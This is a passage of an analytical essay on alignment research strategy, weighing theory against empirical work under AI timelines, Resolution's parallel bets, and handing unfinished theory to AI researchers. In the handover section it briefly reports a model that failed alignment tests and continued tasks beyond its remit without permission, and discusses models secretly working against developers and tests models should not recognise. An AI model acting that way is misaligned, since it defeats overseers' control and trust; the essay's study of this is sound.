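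Timaeus used the argument from dates in its review of 2024, while Resolution relies mainly on parallel bets. The argument from dates depends on a fair chance that a lot of time is left, and the argument from parallel bets depends on choosing projects that fail for different reasons. A slow project can be a sensible hedge in case advanced AI arrives late, yet be useless as one of ten bets on the next three years.

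### Spreading work over arrival dates

Timaeus planned for several time horizons. It hoped to show concrete safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months. In one project with the UK AI Security Institute, it studied whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that could solve the problems. It expected its interpretability work to produce, during 2025, new ways of finding the parts of a network that carry out a given task. New alignment methods, such as better ways of choosing training data, were at least two years away.

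All of these plans rely on SLT, though. If SLT turns out to describe large networks badly, Timaeus's plans will fail whichever timeline is correct. Spreading bets across timelines doesn't reduce that risk.

Toby Ord made a more general case in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. He lists foundational research among the things that can bring large benefits, but only after some years. His example is a book, which takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A five-year research programme would also lose a fifth of its value on his numbers.

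Knowing how much value theory loses doesn't settle whether it beats the alternative. For that, one has to add up what each kind of work would achieve in each scenario:

value of a kind of work = sum over scenarios of (probability × payoff)

The payoffs and probabilities below are invented for illustration. The payoff of 0.1 for theory on the shortest timeline matches the tenfold discount Charbel-Raphaël proposed.

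| Dangerous AI arrives in | Payoff of theory | Payoff of empirical work | Probability, mixed forecast | Probability, confident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3 to 8 years | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Later | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

On the mixed forecast the sums are:

theory: (0.60 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.15 × 3) = 0.76

empirical work: (0.60 × 1) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.15 × 0.5) = 0.925

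More than half of theory's value comes from a scenario with only a 15% chance of happening. Under the confident forecast, theory's value falls to 0.335, while the value of empirical work rises to 0.975.

The middle scenario doesn't affect which kind of work has the higher expected payoff, because both have a payoff of 1 there. With these payoffs, theory does better whenever a late arrival is more than 0.36 times as likely as an early one. On the mixed forecast the ratio is 0.25, so theory does slightly worse.

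The payoffs are as open to dispute as the probabilities. The commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, but thinks the reverse is less true in practice. If that is right, 0.5 is too low a payoff for empirical work in the late scenario. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) recommends investments that have value across scenarios, and warns that many preparations may not mature on the shortest credible timelines. Of the two kinds of work in the table, empirical work fits that recommendation better because its payoff varies much less.

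### Why a mixture needs diminishing returns

Empirical work is more valuable under both forecasts. If each extra researcher adds as much as the one before, the field should therefore put everyone on empirical work. Uncertainty about timelines does not by itself justify splitting researchers between empirical work and theory.

Spreading bets across timelines can be justified by diminishing returns, where the first people to enter an area achieve more than those who come later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that the returns to a research field are roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. One piece of evidence is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially.

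Suppose that a share *x* of the field's resources goes to theory and the rest to empirical work. With logarithmic returns, the field wants the *x* that maximises:

(value of theory × log *x*) + (value of empirical work × log(1 − *x*))

If returns are logarithmic, it is best to divide resources in proportion to the two values. Theory then gets 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.925), or about 45%, on the mixed forecast, and 0.335 ÷ (0.335 + 0.975), or about 26%, on the confident forecast. So even someone who puts an 85% chance on AI within three years would give theory about a quarter of the field's resources.

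The assumption of logarithmic returns matters a lot here. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but returns closer to a square root in young ones, where the value of each additional person falls more slowly. Alignment is a young field, and with square-root returns, theory's share is about 40% on the mixed forecast and only 11% on the confident one.

The logarithmic rule also guarantees theory a share, however little theory is worth, because it puts an enormous value on the first small amount of resources. Cotton-Barratt proposed the rule only for a reasonable range of spending and warned that it breaks down at the very start of a field. A theory programme might deliver nothing until it has enough mathematicians and engineers to test its ideas at scale, in which case a small share could be worse than none. Resolution makes a similar point, that small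 nonprofits will struggle to pay for the engineering that automated research needs. Anyone who uses diminishing returns to defend theory has to explain why returns are already diminishing for a group of the size in question.

### Should short timelines count for more than their probability?

Many people would give the earliest scenario extra weight because it is probably the most dangerous and fewer people will have prepared for it. The commenter on Ord's essay adds that it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. Speaking to Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio.

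In January 2026, Forethought published a rough analysis of the question. It separates the probability of a scenario from people's leverage in it, meaning how much good their work would do if the scenario happened. For work against AI takeover, leverage depends on how much people can reduce the risk and on how good the future would be without a takeover.

Two researchers estimated how good that future would be if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each multiplied together the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious failures of reflection or bargaining. One arrived at 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 for the three dates, and the other at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 timeline by the first estimate,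 and 54% more by the second. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can do that, so it advises them to focus on short timelines. It advises funders differently because money is hard to spend well quickly. It notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and people, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

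This gives only limited support to theoretical work. Raising the value of the middle scenario in the table would help theoretical and empirical work equally, leaving empirical work ahead by the same amount. The estimates for 2045, if they changed anything, would weaken the case for theory, since one researcher values that future at only two thirds of the 2027 one. Still, the advice to focus on short timelines applies to people who can do useful work on them immediately, and a pure mathematician may not be able to. The estimates are also very uncertain. The two researchers' absolute figures for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, and Forethought concedes that estimates made on a different day could easily have favoured short timelines.

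David Manheim sees a simpler mistake. In a comment on Vladimir_Nesov's post about long-horizon research, he accused people of "assuming their modal outcome is effectively certain", where the modal outcome is the single most likely one, and therefore undervaluing research that would matter a great deal in some other scenario. He added that superintelligence could still be a long way off even if an early form of general AI arrives soon, and that aligning the early form wouldn't necessarily address the risks of superintelligence.

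The table shows how serious this mistake can be. In the mixed forecast, AI within three years is the most likely scenario, at 60%. Someone who treats it as certain will value theory at 0.1 and empirical work at 1. With logarithmic returns, theory's share then drops from 45% to 9%.

Real forecasts can be even more spread out than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. Ord reads the forecast as a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, which had just under three years left at the time, 35% during the next term and 37% after that. These periods roughly match the ones in the table. With those probabilities, theory is worth 1.49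 and empirical work 0.82, so theory is the better bet even on Kokotajlo's forecast. The result depends heavily on the payoff of 3 for theory in the late scenario. If that payoff were 1, theory would be worth 0.75, slightly less than empirical work.

Manheim's criticism is fair to anyone who would put no effort into theory because AI will "probably" arrive soon. It is less fair to someone like Hobbhahn, who wrote a plan for one short-timeline scenario and said so. It also doesn't fit Irving, who plans around a three-year timeline while allowing for 20 years.

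### Running many bets before one deadline

The case Resolution's founders make doesn't depend on long timelines. Their launch post describes a set of theoretical and empirical bets, all of which could fail, and says that success in any of them would add to a priori confidence. They know of no single approach that is highly likely to work. They also think safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical, and they stayed independent partly to avoid pressure to narrow their own work in the same way.

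The areas that interest them are:

- **Scalable oversight.** This includes debate, amplification (in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs) and Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
- **Learning theory.** This covers SLT, computational mechanics and other theories of deep learning.
- **Heuristic arguments.** ARC already works on these.
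- **Game theory.** Resolution puts agent foundations under this heading, along with mechanism design, which is the study of rules that lead self-interested players to good outcomes, and open-source game theory, in which players can read one another's code.
- **Personas.** The question is whether a few underlying traits account for much of a model's behaviour, and how those traits form in training.

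Resolution means to start with only some of these, depending on which research directors it can hire.

The arithmetic of parallel bets is attractive. Take ten bets, each with a 5% chance of success, and suppose that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If instead all ten stand or fall together, the chance is only 5%.

However, splitting a staff ten ways leaves few people on each bet. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, which would mean four to eight per bet. If a bet's chance of success rose in proportion to its staff, putting everyone on one bet would raise its chance to 50% and beat the ten-way split. If the chance rose with the square root of the staff, it would reach only 16%. So the case for parallel bets also depends on diminishing returns, though for a different reason from the argument from dates.

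### What could make the bets fail together

Bets become correlated when they share an assumption. Suppose all ten bets need the same assumption to be true, it has a 50% chance of being true, and each bet has a 10% chance of working if it is. Each bet still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls from 40% to 33%. If the assumption instead has a 10% chance of being true, and each bet has a 50% chance of working if it is, the chance of at least one success falls to just under 10%. Adding more bets can't raise that chance above the chance that the shared assumption is true.

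In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared weaknesses of this kind by comparing seven existing alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, including a sudden jump in AI abilities and early deception by the model. They found that the techniques companies can most easily add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. Every technique except Scientist AI was vulnerable if models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

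Three of the seven techniques, debate, amplification and Scientist AI, are on Resolution's list. They come closest to sharing a weakness on cost. Dung and Mai judge that amplification and Scientist AI would be too expensive for companies to adopt willingly, and they are unsure about debate. The three techniques' other weaknesses are fairly different, which is encouraging for Resolution. But the analysis was theoretical, Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and it didn't cover learning theory or agent foundations.

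Most of the bets on Resolution's list share several assumptions. Nearly all have to succeed before the same deadline, and if ASI arrives in 18 months, most will fail for that reason alone. Most also need an AI company to adopt the result. The bets on learning theory, heuristic arguments and personas all depend on ASI coming from neural networks somewhat like today's.

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, singled out that last assumption and argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her example was MIRI's work, which was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. By this standard, agent foundations belongs on Resolution's list because it depends less than the other areas on how developers build the AI. But it is also the area least likely to meet the deadline,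 so it could still be a poor bet even if it reduces one correlation.

Automation may be the most important thing the bets have in common. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from getting AI systems to do much of the research, but it is not confident that this will work in time. If it doesn't, progress on all the bets will slow.

Automated research could also produce many false successes at once. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped to write shortly before the launch, describes an AI system that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't secretly working against its developers. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but if all ten rely on the same wrong account of how models behave, the danger is much greater than they suggest. AI researchers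 that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers also share biases.

Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial control over their own direction, culture and hiring, which should help keep their thinking independent. However, they will all report to Irving, and much of the money comes from one funder. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a single grant larger than the $100 million to $150 million it first set out to raise. Separate organisations with separate funders would be less exposed to one person's misjudgement or one funder's change of mind.

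### Can partial successes fill each other's gaps?

The founders accept some of that exposure because they expect projects in the same organization to help one another. Resolution cites its two parent groups as an example. SLT might show when during training a developer should intervene to shape a model's behaviour, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight might supply that aim, but it runs into problems unless researchers know which habits a model is likely to learn. Debate's dependence on learning theory is another example. Researchers on heuristic arguments have been producing conjectures that complexity theorists may be able to settle. Agent foundations researchers had a distant goal in mind, but their ideas might improve the training of ordinary language models.

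Separate organisations could do this too, but more slowly. If they exchange ideas every six months, a three-year timeline allows only six exchanges.

Partial successes can noticeably raise the odds of overall success if they can be combined. Suppose two areas each have a 5% chance of complete success and a further 20% chance of half a result. If half a result is worthless, the chance that at least one area succeeds is a little under 10%. If two half results can be combined into a complete one, the chance that both areas produce a half adds four percentage points (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of about 14%.

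When one area depends on another, the two are a single bet rather than separate routes to success. If debate works only with help from learning theory, and each part has a 20% chance, the combination has a 4% chance. Resolution's founders describe their areas both as bets that could each succeed alone and as pieces that complete one another. Each description can fit different pairs of areas, but the more the areas depend on each other, the less the 40% figure applies.

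### What one founder should do

Even if the field should put a quarter of its people into theory, it doesn't follow that a particular person should found a theory group. The field might already have enough theorists, or that person might be better at something else.

Defenders of theory can reply that the field has too few theorists. Arb Research's estimates, more than 500 people adjusting models' outputs against 10 to 50 in Timaeus's area, cover only part of the field but give a sense of the imbalance. With logarithmic returns, one more person adds an amount proportional to the value of an area divided by the number of people already in it. Take the confident forecast, which is unfavourable to theory, and the upper figure of 50:

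(0.335 ÷ 50) ÷ (0.975 ÷ 500) ≈ 3.4

The next theorist would do more than three times as much good as the next empirical researcher. With square-root returns the theorist would do about 1.1 times as much, and with constant returns only a third as much.

Comparative advantage can change the choice in either direction. Someone who is twice as good at empirical work as at theory should still choose theory on the logarithmic figure, but not on the square-root figure. Murfet and Riechers came to alignment with years of training in the mathematics they now apply, and they would have given up much of that advantage by switching to model testing. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains their best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

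Neglect is a weaker argument than it looks, since researchers also neglect some ideas because they are bad. Krakovna's test requires assumptions that are reasonable as well as unexplored. The argument also weakens as people act on it. If Resolution brought 60 new people into an area that had 50, the 3.4 figure would fall to about 1.6. Its hiring won't add that many, since some of its staff already worked at Timaeus, and Resolution admits that it may be competing with other groups for a small supply of experienced researchers. But a mathematician considering starting a group at the end of 2026 can no longer assume, as Timaeus could in 2023, that hardly anyone else will fund or do the work.

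## Can unfinished theory be handed to AI researchers?

The calculations so far assume that people finish the research themselves. In April 2025, Vladimir_Nesov dropped that assumption and argued that if AI systems will soon do alignment research, theorists can start work today that AI will complete. It then matters much less that people alone would need decades.

### The argument step by step

Vladimir_Nesov's post is only a few paragraphs long. Its reasoning has four steps:

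1. In the run-up to very powerful AI, AI systems will do alignment research, at first with people and later perhaps on their own.
2. Somebody has to choose what they work on, and people can only direct them to questions that someone has already made clear.
3. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can judge whether AI should pursue it and steer the AI that does.
4. Partial progress on an agenda therefore improves the instructions people can give, even if the agenda is decades from any use. Without that progress, people must rely more on the AI's own judgement.

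None of this requires AI to arrive late. In the portfolio argument, theory earned most of its value if dangerous AI took more than eight years to arrive. A handover would add value if it arrived within three. The invented payoffs in that argument gave theory 0.1 in the early scenario and empirical work 1. On the mixed forecast, theory catches up with empirical work when its early payoff reaches *p*:

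(0.60 × *p*) + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.925, so *p* ≈ 0.38

For someone who puts an 85% chance on AI within three years, *p* has to reach about 0.85. In the early scenario, the possibility of handing theory to AI researchers would have to make it nearly as valuable as near-term safety work, which is a demanding requirement for an unfinished agenda.

Vladimir_Nesov thinks the argument applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability and AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its developer) could plausibly be useful soon without any handover, while agent foundations may be useful on a short timeline only if it is handed over. This shows where the argument makes the most difference, but not that agent foundations is worth more than interpretability, which was Charbel-Raphaël's complaint.

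### What a head start is worth

If an agenda would take people 30 years, AI researchers working 60 times as fast could finish it in six months. If people first did two years of the work, the AI researchers would need 5.6 months to do the remaining 28 years' worth, a saving of 12 days.

The time saved by a head start is therefore worth little. To be valuable, a head start has to provide something the AI would not supply well by itself, such as a good choice of question or a way to recognise a wrong answer.

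A commenter called Mis-Understandings distinguished the number of AI researchers working in parallel from the speed of each one, which the figure of 60 also doesn't do. The number may grow faster than the speed. Sixty researchers can try 60 proofs of a lemma at once, but they can't develop the later parts of a theory before the earlier parts those depend on. Mis-Understandings concluded that it is most important now to work out how to verify an approach and whether it is workable, which favours doing the hard part first.

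A handover also requires a long enough period in which AI can do the research but is not yet too dangerous to use for it. Someone has to direct the AI to the agenda and judge the results, which may contain errors that nobody notices.

AI has met the first half of that requirement for precisely stated mathematics. OpenAI gave an internal version of its Astra model ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), it found solutions for less than $2,000 each.

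It is less clear whether such AI is safe to use. In 2025, Kabir Kumar, another commenter, objected that the argument assumes AI that can help massively with research will have little agency of its own. Someone else replied that current systems fit that description. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed alignment tests and continued with tasks outside its remit without the user's permission. Resolution accepts that AI capable of automating alignment research may already be misaligned when it arrives.

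Nobody knows how long the safe interval will be. A handover would shorten the research and probably the engineering, but a company could still take a year to adopt the result. In the example above, six months of AI research plus a year for adoption would require a safe interval of at least 18 months.

### Who will direct the AI?

Most of the disagreement under Vladimir_Nesov's post was about who would put AI to work on these agendas. Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI companies will own the agents doing this research, and that the companies' leaders will choose what the agents work on or defer to the agents' own choice. If the leaders don't respect an agenda, he argued, the agents will probably never pursue it, and the human work on it will have been wasted. He therefore thought researchers should focus on building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Good credentials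 might also get them hired to supervise the agents while AI can carry out research but not manage it.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth) said this was "entirely the wrong picture". He argued that no company had a lasting lead and that the best models did not stay private for long. As long as one leading company kept selling access, outsiders could run their own agendas on nearly the best AI available. They would need skill in using AI researchers but wouldn't have to persuade a company's leaders.

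Lucas Teixeira replied that AI companies own the compute, and that once AI can speed up AI research, they will use more of that compute for their own projects and sell less of it. Outsiders may work faster than before and still fall behind, because what matters is alignment's progress relative to AI capabilities. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would be short of compute. He also expected at least some companies to keep selling their models, because building AI and using it take different skills.

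Thane Ruthenis gave reasons why they might stop. A model that is very useful for cyberwarfare could bring lawsuits and political pressure. A model that makes it easy to start a competitive business might earn its owner more if nobody else had it. Companies might also sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated, a 90-day delay could leave the public with a model as far behind the best one as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Ruthenis hoped that a company friendly to alignment research would secure early access and share it with trusted researchers.

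### What happened to access in 2026

Within a year, companies had begun to restrict their most capable models. According to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by TIME, Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to vetted customers in April, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.4-Cyber and its biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the US government then ordered Anthropic, in early June, to stop non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. Ruthenis had foreseen vetting by companies, and had also expected China's government to stop DeepSeek from offering free public access.

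The June restrictions were short, however. Anthropic's suspension lasted almost three weeks, and OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, that it planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available in "the coming weeks". That summer, volunteers used both Fable and GPT-5.6 on a conjecture from alignment theory. Researchers could also use GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and that no company or government could withdraw. On several benchmarks, it performed nearly as well as the best American models. Wentworth was therefore right about work that can wait a few weeks or that a slightly weaker model can do.

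By autumn the restrictions had become more selective. Google at first limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers. Anthropic built Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the same model, but as Xataka notes, Fable has extra safeguards covering biology, cybersecurity and AI model research. The safeguards on AI model research could hinder alignment researchers who study how training shapes a model, but are less likely to affect someone proving a theorem.

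The largest gap may now be between public models and those that companies have never released. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, citing Axios, reported in November that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, Wentworth's answer will fail for any research that needs the best AI. One option under consideration is to offer such models only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications, which might suit a theorist with a well-defined problem.

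Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* also supported Ruthenis's commercial reason, arguing in July that a company with a narrow lead might do best to keep its top model to itself and build products that rivals can't match. But this would probably destroy the company's income from selling model access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed the idea that week.

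Whether the compute is affordable depends on how much of an agenda someone wants to hand over. At $2,000 a problem, a tiny nonprofit could afford several attempts, though Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve. A whole agenda costs far more. Resolution says that successful automation "means lots of tokens", the units in which companies charge for AI use. It is preparing to raise at least $1 billion, ten times its initial target, if its early work goes well. Resolution says in its grant announcement that it plans no large training runs of its own, so it can devote more of its money to AI labour.

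Outsiders can sometimes get access to unreleased models. Clark reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a quantum computing problem that had been open since 2008. Credibility presumably helps outsiders get access, as Jurkovic would expect. According to Resolution, good security may also be a condition. Even then, a company might be unable to share a model if the decision isn't its alone, as in June.

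### Two ways to hand over a research agenda

Suppose a small agent foundations group closes and leaves AI researchers the aim "design an AI that lets people switch it off". The AI researchers might propose a system that never learns what the switch does, or one that switches itself off at the first opportunity. Both meet the aim as written. The AI researchers could write 100 papers, each with valid theorems and a different definition of "lets", but someone would still have to read them to find out whether any definition captured what the group had wanted. If the AI researchers chose the definition, people would be relying on AI judgement, and Vladimir_Nesov hoped to reduce that reliance.

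In the other version, the group leaves a precise conjecture. The group defines an agent as a rule for choosing actions in a decision problem with finitely many states. In some of these states, a person presses the switch. The agent must never give up anything to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise do its job as well as an agent with no switch. The group conjectures that no agent can meet all these conditions in every such problem. It also leaves six small problems for which it has worked out the right behaviour by hand, and a failed proof with the faulty step marked.

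AI researchers could begin at once by searching for an agent that meets the conditions in every problem. If they found one, the conjecture would be false, and people could test the agent, starting with the six worked examples. If the search failed, the AI researchers could attempt a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They could make 100 attempts in parallel and discard the failures without anyone reading them. The worked examples would also help people notice if an AI had changed a definition to make the proof easier.

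For years, contributors to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences posted exact conjectures about sequences whose first terms anyone could compute, without planning to hand them over. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that language models have now settled many of these conjectures, in one case for $17. The model proved a stronger result than a 2011 conjecture had claimed. For a 2009 conjecture about writing odd numbers as sums of a prime and other terms, it checked every possible combination for a number above a billion and found that none worked.

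Even a perfect set of test cases would not show that the shutdown conditions are right, or that a theorem about finite decision problems applies to neural networks. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that AI models do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. So a theorist preparing for a handover should spend more time on definitions, stated open problems and ways to check answers, and less on finishing results. Jurkovic would also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easy, though he notes that such projects can help a group earn credibility.

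The possibility of a handover to AI researchers changes how useful some of the groups' work looks. By 2024, Dovetail had produced mostly exposition, which is modest progress toward solving alignment but useful preparation for a handover. Orthogonal left formal definitions of its goal for AI to examine, but little precise work on how to build an AI that pursues it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published summaries of open problems in learning theory, which give newcomers, human or AI, a place to start. The summaries arrange the problems by the stage at which an algorithm would fail to learn.

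### A conjecture from alignment theory that AI helped to prove

The closest real case to the handover Vladimir_Nesov described comes from Wentworth's agenda. He and David Lorell study natural latents, which are meant to explain when different minds will form the same concepts. Their answer would matter to anyone who wants to define an AI's goal in human concepts.

Take a coin of unknown bias that someone tosses in two long batches. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch from the other, and anyone can estimate the bias from either batch alone. The bias is then approximately a natural latent. For two observed variables *X* and *Y* and a latent Λ, there are two ways to measure how far Λ falls short of the ideal:

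stochastic error = I(*X*;*Y*|Λ) + I(Λ;*X*|*Y*) + I(Λ;*Y*|*X*)

deterministic error = I(*X*;*Y*|Λ) + H(Λ|*X*) + H(Λ|*Y*)

Here I is the information two variables carry about each other, and H is the uncertainty left in one variable, both given whatever follows the bar. The deterministic measure is stricter, because its error is small only if one can work out Λ almost exactly from *X* alone and from *Y* alone. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever some latent has a small stochastic error, another has a deterministic error at most *C* times as large, with the same constant *C* in every case.

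In 2025, researchers working on natural latents offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. They then published their own proof, with a constant of about 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of work on it, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They couldn't repair it, but they left useful test cases. For two correlated fair coin flips, the best deterministic error was at most about 1.82 times the best stochastic error, and searches over somewhat larger examples found no higher ratio. Harwood and Gillen guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture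 within a year or two.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with frontier models, Lorell published a Lean proof with *C* = 1771. Readers soon used AI to reduce the constant to 698 and then to 96, and to extend the result to more than two observed variables. One reader had independently formalized the conjecture before the proof appeared. The proof worked for that version too, which was good evidence that the AI had proved the intended statement.

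AI also helped identify which related statements were false. A reader wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent would do at least as well on the first term, I(*X*;*Y*|Λ), and only the other two could grow. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample with two correlated coin flips, where the stochastic latent reveals *X* with a small probability λ and otherwise reveals nothing. A deterministic latent can't reveal *X* only some of the time. If it reveals nothing, its first term is too large, and if it reveals anything, its other terms add up to at least 1/λ times those of the stochastic latent. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, no constant factor can bound that increase. Claude also proposed a weaker statement that avoids the problem, so it did more than prove statements people had already written down.

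This is good evidence that AI can finish a well-prepared piece of alignment theory after people get stuck. It is much weaker evidence that AI can take over a whole agenda, because people had already supplied the definitions, the conjecture and numerical reasons to believe it. One reader also spent about two weeks prompting Fable to prove the same conjecture, but gave up after it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times. The result may also matter less than its authors had hoped, since a reader who helped extend it did not think it particularly important to the broader agenda.

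In other alignment research, AI has either worked more closely with people or worked on problems that didn't require theory. For *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), a theoretical paper on supervising AI, the researchers wrote the main lower bound and its proof themselves. They also came up with the ideas for an extension to debate, then guided AI in drafting the proofs, which they corrected and checked. At Anthropic, AI agents reduced ten measurable alignment failures, including deception. For deception, their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. A benchmark checked the agents' work, as Lean did for natural latents. Empirical agendas often have such measures, but agent foundations mostly doesn't, so it is one of the hardest fields to hand over to AI even though it has the most to gain.

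### Questions that suit people may not suit AI

Mis-Understandings raised the further difficulty that a handover assumes lines of research that are fruitful for people will be fruitful for AI, which is reasonable but not certain. AI might do better with ideas people would never think of, in which case a human agenda could steer it away from them.

The natural latents proof is a mild example of the mismatch. Lorell found it too ugly to write out in prose and had hoped for a simpler one that would help explain why the problem was so hard. A proof that people can't learn from still settles the conjecture, and AI can build on it, but it gives people less help in choosing the next question.

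There may also be research that people should keep for themselves. Mis-Understandings suggested ways of hiding things from AI, and work that is hard to explain or judge, since people should trust an AI researcher's good faith less than a human's. David Manheim replied that AI could still usefully investigate all of these, despite the higher bar. That seems right for work that is merely hard to judge, because people can demand stronger evidence. Hiding things from AI is a better candidate for an exception, because an AI that designs a test models are not supposed to recognise has the information needed to recognise it, and any later model trained on its notes may have it too.

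## Does theory make AI-assisted alignment research faster or more reliable?

If AI takes over alignment research, it will soon produce more results than people can read, and some will be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Resolution's founders think automating the work depends mainly on telling real progress from apparent progress, and that theory helps with this. If they are right, a theory can be useful long before it is complete, provided it helps people catch enough bad results that they can let AI do more of the research.

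### How theory could filter out false progress

The founders claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds. They don't say where these numbers come from, but rare failures are one way to make sense of them. A model that passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it handles a million requests a day, it might fail 3,000 times a day. That estimate applies only to requests like the ones in the tests, whereas a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test.

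The founders don't want proofs to replace experiments. They call their theories "toy", meaning much simpler than real AI systems, so an experiment can always add something to a proof. What they want is two filters that catch different errors. Take 100 results from AI researchers, of which 10 are right, and suppose that experiments pass all 10 right ones and a fifth of the 90 wrong ones:

10 right + 18 wrong = 28 results, 36% of them right

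If a theoretical check passes the 10 right ones again and a fifth of the wrong ones that are left, the outcome is:

10 right + 3.6 wrong = 13.6 results, 74% of them right

The founders expect theory to let one person supervise more AI researchers at once, because people would have half as many results to read and could trust each one about twice as much.

These invented figures assume that the two filters miss different errors. If the theory and the experiments share a bad definition, the same 18 wrong results may pass both, and the second filter adds nothing. The theory also has to accept correct results. Much of deep learning works for reasons nobody can explain, so a theoretical check could reject real discoveries, and if it rejected half of them, five out of ten would be lost.

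### From a definition to an experiment and back

Resolution wants AI to speed up the ordinary scientific loop, in which people explain some experiments with a theory, derive predictions from it and test them. An imaginary project in SLT shows who would do what:

1. People choose a definition. They want to know when a network stops memorising answers and learns a general rule, so they define a quantity that should fall at that moment.
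2. AI models try to prove that it does, under stated assumptions, and check their attempts in Lean.
3. The models derive a prediction, for instance that the quantity will fall shortly before the network gets better at unfamiliar problems.
4. Coding agents train 200 small networks. The prediction holds in 160 of them and fails in 40.
5. The agents find that all 40 failures took unusually large steps during training. The theorem describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and large steps may carry a real network far from that ideal. People then decide whether to restrict the theorem, change the definition or drop the idea.

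The theorem and the experiment together give the team a specific assumption to investigate. Without the theorem, an empirical team might have reported that the measure works 80% of the time. Theorists might have kept proving results about networks that nobody trains if they hadn't had the experiment.

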